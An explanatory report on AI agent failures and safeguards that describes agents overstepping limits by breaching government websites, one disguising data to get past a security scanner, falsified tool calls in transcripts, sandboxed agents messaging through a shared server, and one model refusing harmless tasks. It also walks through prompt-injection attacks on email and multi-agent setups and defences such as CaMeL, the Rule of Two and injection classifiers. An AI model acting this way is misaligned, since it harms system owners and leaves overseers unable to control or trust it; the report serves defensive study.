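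In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee that the company now monitors its models in real time during tests. He said this had allowed it to tell the New South Wales government about another improper access within 48 hours. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that the agent had entered a research database at the state's crime statistics office. At the same hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said his company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases on Australian sites.

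On 10 November, Australia's government said it would require AI companies to report such incidents immediately, according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. This could eventually produce a better count than voluntary disclosures. But Infobae notes that the announcement didn't define when a model is out of control, so companies may not know which incidents to report.

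### Agents with small or local models

There is little evidence about how small or local agents fail in everyday use. The Hugging Face, Medicare and AISI reports concern models that ran in large organisations' research systems. No comparable investigation seems to exist for a personal agent, such as OpenClaw, running on a small local model.

An OpenClaw failure wouldn't necessarily be good evidence about small models because, as Qualcomm points out, most people who install OpenClaw connect it to a model in the cloud. If the agent deleted files on someone's laptop, a large hosted model might well have made the decision. An incident report would have to name the model, its compression and the tools it could use before anyone could draw a conclusion about small models.

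Some small models made frequent errors in controlled tests, such as those of home automation and phone commands. These tests are the best substitute for evidence from real use, but they measure wrong actions under known conditions, not how much trouble those actions cause in people's homes.

A lack of reports isn't evidence that local agents are safe. OpenAI and Anthropic could search their own records after the first incidents became public, but if an agent runs entirely on a laptop, only the owner has a record of its actions, and only if the harness keeps one. An owner who notices that a file is missing may never find out that the agent deleted it.

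### How capability changes the risk

Researchers have measured ordinary mistakes fairly well. Smaller models generally choose tools and fill in their arguments less accurately than larger ones, and they lose track of long tasks sooner, though there are exceptions on narrow jobs.

There is less evidence that stronger models are more likely to exceed their authority. AISI's figures imply the following results for the models in its 122 runs:

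| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

Capability may not have caused the difference. The models come from different companies and were trained differently, which may affect their willingness to break rules as well as their ability. The runs also weren't fully independent, because some agents used accounts that earlier ones had left behind. Even with independent runs, zero in 44 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

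OpenAI's account of a model built for long tasks, reported by IT Brief New Zealand, offers a more direct comparison. In one test, the model took about an hour to find a weakness that let it post some material. Earlier models had failed to post it and given up on that part of the task. This suggests the earlier models stopped partly because they couldn't find a way, so a weaker model's good record may reflect a lack of ability more than respect for limits. But this is only one example, and it comes from the company that made the models.

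The same source describes another case that checking one action at a time would have missed. The model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem, and when a security scanner blocked its first attempt, it disguised what it was sending. A weaker model might have stopped at the error message after its first attempt.

Training may make a model both more skilled and more likely to test limits. During a training run that contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured a rise in attempts to find hidden files and test the limits of the model's tools. Training then rewarded some of these attempts. OpenAI thinks the rewards may have made the model more likely to use similar methods later, but it hasn't shown how much of the incident this explains.

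Agents can also share abilities. In the Hugging Face attack, agents could use methods they hadn't discovered because others had posted them. A small model could probably sometimes follow instructions left by a stronger one, even if it could never have worked them out alone. The incident doesn't test this, because all the agents used highly capable models.

Nobody has measured which kind of agent does more damage overall. Suppose that over 10,000 tasks, a small model makes 500 mistakes that cost an average of £2 each to fix, or £1,000 in total. A stronger model makes 50 such mistakes, which cost £100, but has a one in 100 chance of causing a security breach that costs £100,000. That risk adds £1,000 to its expected cost, for a total of £1,100. A slightly lower chance of a breach would make the stronger model less costly than the small one, and the tests so far don't give a reliable figure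 for that chance.

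## Which safeguards limit what an agent can damage?

Developers cannot rule out mistakes or prompt injection, but the software around the model can limit the harm they cause. Some safeguards withhold abilities from the agent before it starts, some check its actions as it works, and others help people repair the damage afterwards.

### Before the agent acts

An agent uses a service through a credential, such as a password or an access token. An email assistant that has the user's password can do anything the user can, including delete the account. If the assistant instead has a token that only allows reading, the mail service will refuse to send a message, whatever the model writes. Security engineers use the term "least privilege" for giving an agent only the permissions its job requires.

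An agent with narrow permissions still has abilities that can be misused. In *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), OpenAI warns employers that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a study of permissions for groups of agents, describes 14 cases in which an attack used the same type of action as the user's own task. An agent allowed to make payments so that it can pay the rent could also send money to a thief, unless its permission specifies the recipient.

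A short-lived credential limits how long a thief can use a stolen copy. It does less to restrain the agent itself, since an agent that sends one message a second could send 900 in 15 minutes. An agent that works overnight also needs a way to renew its credentials, and an attacker who controls the renewal can keep getting new ones.

A limit on total daily spending is safer than a limit on each purchase, because an agent limited to £50 per purchase can still spend £1,000 in 20 purchases. The bank or payment service should enforce the limit, because a model can fail to follow one written in its instructions.

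None of these safeguards stops an agent that gets in without permission. The OpenAI agent that entered Australia's Medicare statistics site used a security flaw, so limiting its credentials wouldn't have kept it out.

### While the agent acts

A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files, programs and network addresses software can reach. If a coding agent works on a copy of a project inside a sandbox, it can delete every file in the copy without changing the original. *AgentSys* (2026) describes an earlier system, IsolateGPT, that gives each application its own sandbox, so malicious text in one application is less likely to affect another.

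A sandbox doesn't make the code inside it safe to use elsewhere, and the developer will eventually copy that code out and run it. Any shared service is also a possible way out, as OpenAI found in July when supposedly isolated agents exchanged messages through a server for installing software.

The harness can check each tool call before running it. For example, it could refuse to email anyone outside the user's address book or to send more than ten messages an hour. Such rules work the same way every time, and a developer can test them, but they cover only the problems the developer anticipated. With these two rules, a colleague in the address book can still receive the wrong document.

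When the rules don't determine whether an action is allowed, the harness can ask the user to approve it. Ordinary code should copy the exact recipient, amount and attachments from the tool call to the confirmation screen, because a description written by the model may omit a detail that would have worried the user. If the agent can operate the screen, it must also be prevented from pressing "OK" itself.

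Asking a person to confirm actions can preserve some useful ones that a strict rule would block, but not all. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, *Bounded Agents* reports a drop of 8.6 percentage points in usefulness even when a simulated person could approve some of the blocked actions. A simulated person doesn't get tired of reviewing requests, so real users might catch fewer harmful ones.

### After the agent acts

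Without logs, an owner may never learn what happened, though logs don't prevent harm. The harness or operating system should write the log somewhere the agent can't edit it. An agent's own account isn't enough, since METR's investigators found falsified tool calls in some transcripts from the Hugging Face incident.

A record of tool calls can also omit their effects. For example, a call named `tidy_folder` might start a program that uploads the folder to a website. *Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a system that links the agent's records to the operating system's records of programs, files and network connections, so an investigator can trace an effect to its cause.

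Undo works best when the developer plans for it. A file service can keep old versions, and a mail program can hold each message for ten minutes before sending it. *Kairos* (2026) applies transactions, a database technique that completes a group of changes together or cancels them all. *Kairos* argues that most defences decide whether to allow an action as soon as the agent requests it, so they refuse actions influenced by untrusted text even when the task needs them. Delaying the final commitment gives software more time to check an action, but software still can't retrieve a message that someone has already read.

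When something goes wrong, the owner needs to cancel the agent's credentials as well as close its window, because scheduled tasks and other agents it started may otherwise continue. The owner also has to tell the people affected.

### An email assistant with fewer abilities

An email assistant that can read messages, search private files and send replies has all the access it needs to leak a confidential contract. A stranger could trigger the leak by emailing the user a hidden instruction to find the contract and send it back.

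Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) addresses this combination. Until software can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- [A] It processes untrustworthy input.
- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should have a person's approval or another reliable check. Meta based the rule partly on Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", a similar combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out.

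Here is what happens when a developer restricts one ability of the email assistant at a time:

| Restriction | Harm it prevents | What the user loses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only messages from approved senders | A stranger's email can't reach the model | Help with new contacts | An attacker may take over an approved sender's account |
| Don't search files | The assistant can't find and send the contract | Answers that need a document | It can still leak other emails |
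| See only the current message, with no files | It can't leak other emails or files | Answers that need any earlier information | It can send a false or offensive reply |
| Reply only to the original sender | It can't forward private data to someone else | Forwarding and new conversations | The original sender may be the attacker |
| Write drafts for the user to send | It can't send an email alone | Automatic replies | The user may send a bad draft without reading it |

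Without file search, the assistant would still have access to private data in the inbox, so it would still have all three of Meta's properties. Restricting replies to the original sender could still let private data reach an attacker, because the sender is often the person who planted the instruction.

Drafts are a good compromise for most people, provided the assistant has no other way to send data out. If it can also open web pages, it could leak private information to a site's owner by putting it in the web address. Meta suggests that a travel assistant with access to private data visit only addresses supplied by trusted sources, never ones it wrote itself.

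An agent's abilities can change during a task. In Meta's example, an agent reads the internet first, then loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The developer would also have to restrict changes to those systems, since an instruction the agent picked up online could otherwise cause it to delete something. Starting a new session clears the old text from the context, but not from any notes the agent saved.

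The rule is easy to apply and much clearer than a general warning to be careful, but it covers only the worst results of prompt injection. An assistant that reads messages only from approved senders satisfies the rule and can still send one client's contract to another by mistake. Meta acknowledges this limit and also warns that a user may approve an action without thinking.

### Separating untrusted text from actions

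CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, lets an agent keep all three abilities but prevents the text it reads from determining its actions. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, building on a pattern that Willison proposed in 2023.

The design uses two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program, without seeing any emails or files. A quarantined model reads those, but has no tools. For the request "Send Anna the document she asked for", the program might look like this:

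```
message = latest_email(sender="Anna")
title = quarantined_model("Which document does Anna want?", message)
document = find_file(title)
send_email(recipient="Anna", attachment=document)
```

The privileged model finishes writing this program before the agent opens Anna's email. If the email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the program has no step that would do it. The instruction might mislead the quarantined model, but that model can only return a value for `title`.

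That value could still do harm, because the email might cause the quarantined model to return "Payroll", and the program would then fetch that file. CaMeL therefore has a second layer, which *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. The software that runs the program labels each value with its source and the people allowed to read it. Before a tool runs, a policy written in ordinary code checks the labels. If Anna isn't allowed to read the payroll file, the policy blocks the email to her.

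The policy can't identify which document Anna should have received. If she is allowed to read both the final contract and an old draft, a misleading message could still cause the agent to send her the wrong one.

Checking each action only as it happens can also waste work. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security agent that needs approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL might run a long investigation and detect only at the last step that its program lacks a step requesting approval. Their extension checks the whole program before running it and can have the model repair it.

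### What CaMeL achieves on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a widely used test of prompt injection, with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals in its current form. The tasks cover office work, Slack messages, banking and travel. Researchers measure how many tasks an agent completes and how often an attack achieves its goal.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits CaMeL with stopping nearly all AgentDojo attacks while maintaining "comparable task performance". Later tests support the security claim much better than the performance claim. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. The paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59. SecureClaw's developers had to adapt CaMeL for the comparison, which may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage.

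CaMeL's policy checks account for some of its lost usefulness. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks three times each. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 67% of them with the checks off and 37.5% with the checks on. With the checks on, it resisted every attack in the runs that finished.

Planning in advance alone stopped many of the attacks. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed an action that a normal program for the user's task would never contain. One exception was a task in which the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, which removed the separation between text and instructions. With policies off, CaMeL wrote a program that could carry out whatever the file said, and an attack succeeded with both models tested.

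Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, measured the cost of advance planning alone, with no policies. They divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacks against each model:

| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Successful attacks without CaMeL | Successful attacks with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
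| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

Fable refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because it detected a security test. Excluding those tasks, its score fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%.

Stronger models lost less because they were better at writing a complete program in advance. Most failures happened when the agent discovered that it needed an extra step only after reading something. This is a problem for running CaMeL entirely on a phone, where the planner would be a small model. Flash Lite had a low attack success rate without CaMeL, but it completed only 28% of its tasks, so it may have failed at the attacker's task too.

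The protection lowered GPT-5.5's score by 13 points and seemed unnecessary against the attacks tested. But those attacks were fixed, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which people who adapted their attacks succeeded against every frontier model.

The few attacks that still succeeded did so because one agent included untrusted text in its request to another, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. In one demonstration, with both agents running CaMeL, a user asked for a summary of job applicants on Slack. The first agent got the data from a database that contained a planted instruction and pasted the summary into its request to the second agent, which emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Passing untrusted text in a separate field stopped all the attacks but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's task success by another 15.5 points.

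Garby and colleagues also found gaps in how CaMeL tracks data. A program can reveal a secret by leaving a value unchanged, and CaMeL doesn't label a value as secret if the step that would have changed it never runs. Their own system is mathematically proven to prevent this kind of leak. It completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2. Across three models, two of its 1,296 attacked runs failed. In both, the user had told the agent to pay whatever a file said.

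Agents that work through screenshots are harder to protect this way, because the planner has to anticipate every window and pop-up without seeing the screen. The programs in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had about 40 branches on average, compared with four for AgentDojo, and kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. An attacker couldn't add a new action, but a fake button could still lead the agent down the wrong branch.

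CaMeL might suit a system that mixes hosted and local models. A strong hosted model could write the program from the user's request, while a small model on the phone reads the private emails. The hosted model's provider would then see the request but not the emails. Peters-Gill and colleagues used the same model for both roles, so their results don't show how well this would work.

### Small models as screens

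A small model can also screen each incoming message or proposed action and flag anything suspicious. It can run on the user's device, so checking an email doesn't require sending it to another company. Meta's Prompt Guard, for example, is a model that flags possible prompt injections in text.

The measured error rates are a reason for caution. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoDojo* that PIGuard, a small classifier, stopped every fixed attack on an agent using GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of adaptive attacks succeeded. The classifier must have missed at least that share, since a successful attack had to get past it and also persuade the agent.

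False alarms matter as well. Suppose a user receives 10,000 emails, of which ten contain an injection. A screen that misses 28% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary emails would catch about seven attacks, miss three and flag 100 harmless messages. About 93% of its warnings would be wrong, and the user might soon stop reading them. (The 1% is an assumption, but even a rate of 0.1% would produce more false alarms than real ones.)

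There is less evidence on how well small models judge actions. Models that often acted on the wrong device in the home-automation tests would be poor judges of another model's commands, and StepGate's risk classifier didn't clearly beat random selection.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) conjectures that persistent attackers will always find ways around defences that rely on a model to separate instructions from data, and the PIGuard result is consistent with this. A small screening model is therefore most useful when it can only require an extra confirmation or block an action. If its approval lets an agent skip other checks, each missed attack becomes more dangerous.

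### Who can enforce a safeguard

A safeguard works only if the person or company responsible for it controls the right part of the system:

| Who | What they can enforce | What is outside their control |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model's provider | Filters, account suspensions and limits on tools it runs | What the user's own software does with a tool call |
| Phone's operating system | Which apps and data an agent can open, and a confirmation screen it can't operate | What an online service does with data it has received |
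| Employer | Work accounts, network access, short-lived credentials and central logs | Agents on employees' personal devices |
| Person running open software | Separate accounts, a sandbox, backups and every setting on the machine | The online services the agent uses |

Local software can protect strongly against damage even when its model has weak safeguards. For example, an open-weight model that complies with any request can't empty a bank account if the agent has no access to the bank. A carefully trained hosted model can still do a lot of damage if the agent has the owner's password and no sandbox.

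People who run open software have the most control but usually the least help. According to *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026), most general defences assume that agents run in the cloud and use trustworthy tools. Someone who installs a stranger's calendar tool on a laptop can't rely on either assumption. CaMeL wouldn't solve the problem of untrusted tools, because it controls when a tool runs and what data it receives, but not what the tool's code does afterwards.

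A phone's operating system may be the best place to protect ordinary users. It can apply the same permissions to an agent whether the model is local or hosted, and users don't have to build their own sandbox. An employer can set similar limits for its staff and can also assign someone to read the logs.

### Responsibility and official guidance

Suppose a company's email assistant sends a confidential file to a stranger. The employee using it may only have asked for a summary of the morning's emails. The model's developer could have trained the model to resist injected instructions, and the agent's developer could have required confirmation. The company that deployed the agent chose which data to connect to it and could have denied it access to the file.

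Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI puts much of the responsibility on organisations in that position. The government's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched it on 22 January 2026. As Baker McKenzie (2026) summarises it, organisations should:

- assess and limit risks before deployment
- make people meaningfully accountable
- use technical controls
- help users act responsibly

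The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The framework applies to every organisation that deploys agents in Singapore, including those that buy them. The authority updated it on 20 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

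American guidance on agents is less developed. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working with industry on technical standards and open protocols through its *AI Agent Standards Initiative*. ExecutiveGov lists research on agent security and identity among the initiative's priorities. The law firm Pillsbury reports that NIST has released a concept paper on how software and AI agents should identify themselves and obtain authorisation. This work could help a bank tell a customer from the customer's agent, which a shared password doesn't do. NIST's standards are generally voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires them.

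The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its duties for general-purpose models fall on the model's provider and don't require anyone to give an email assistant narrow permissions. The Act's stricter rules for high-risk systems require human oversight and record-keeping. They cover particular uses, such as recruitment, so they could apply to an agent that ranks job applicants but probably not to one that answers ordinary email. If the email assistant leaks personal data, the company also has duties under European data-protection law, whether a person or an agent sent the message.
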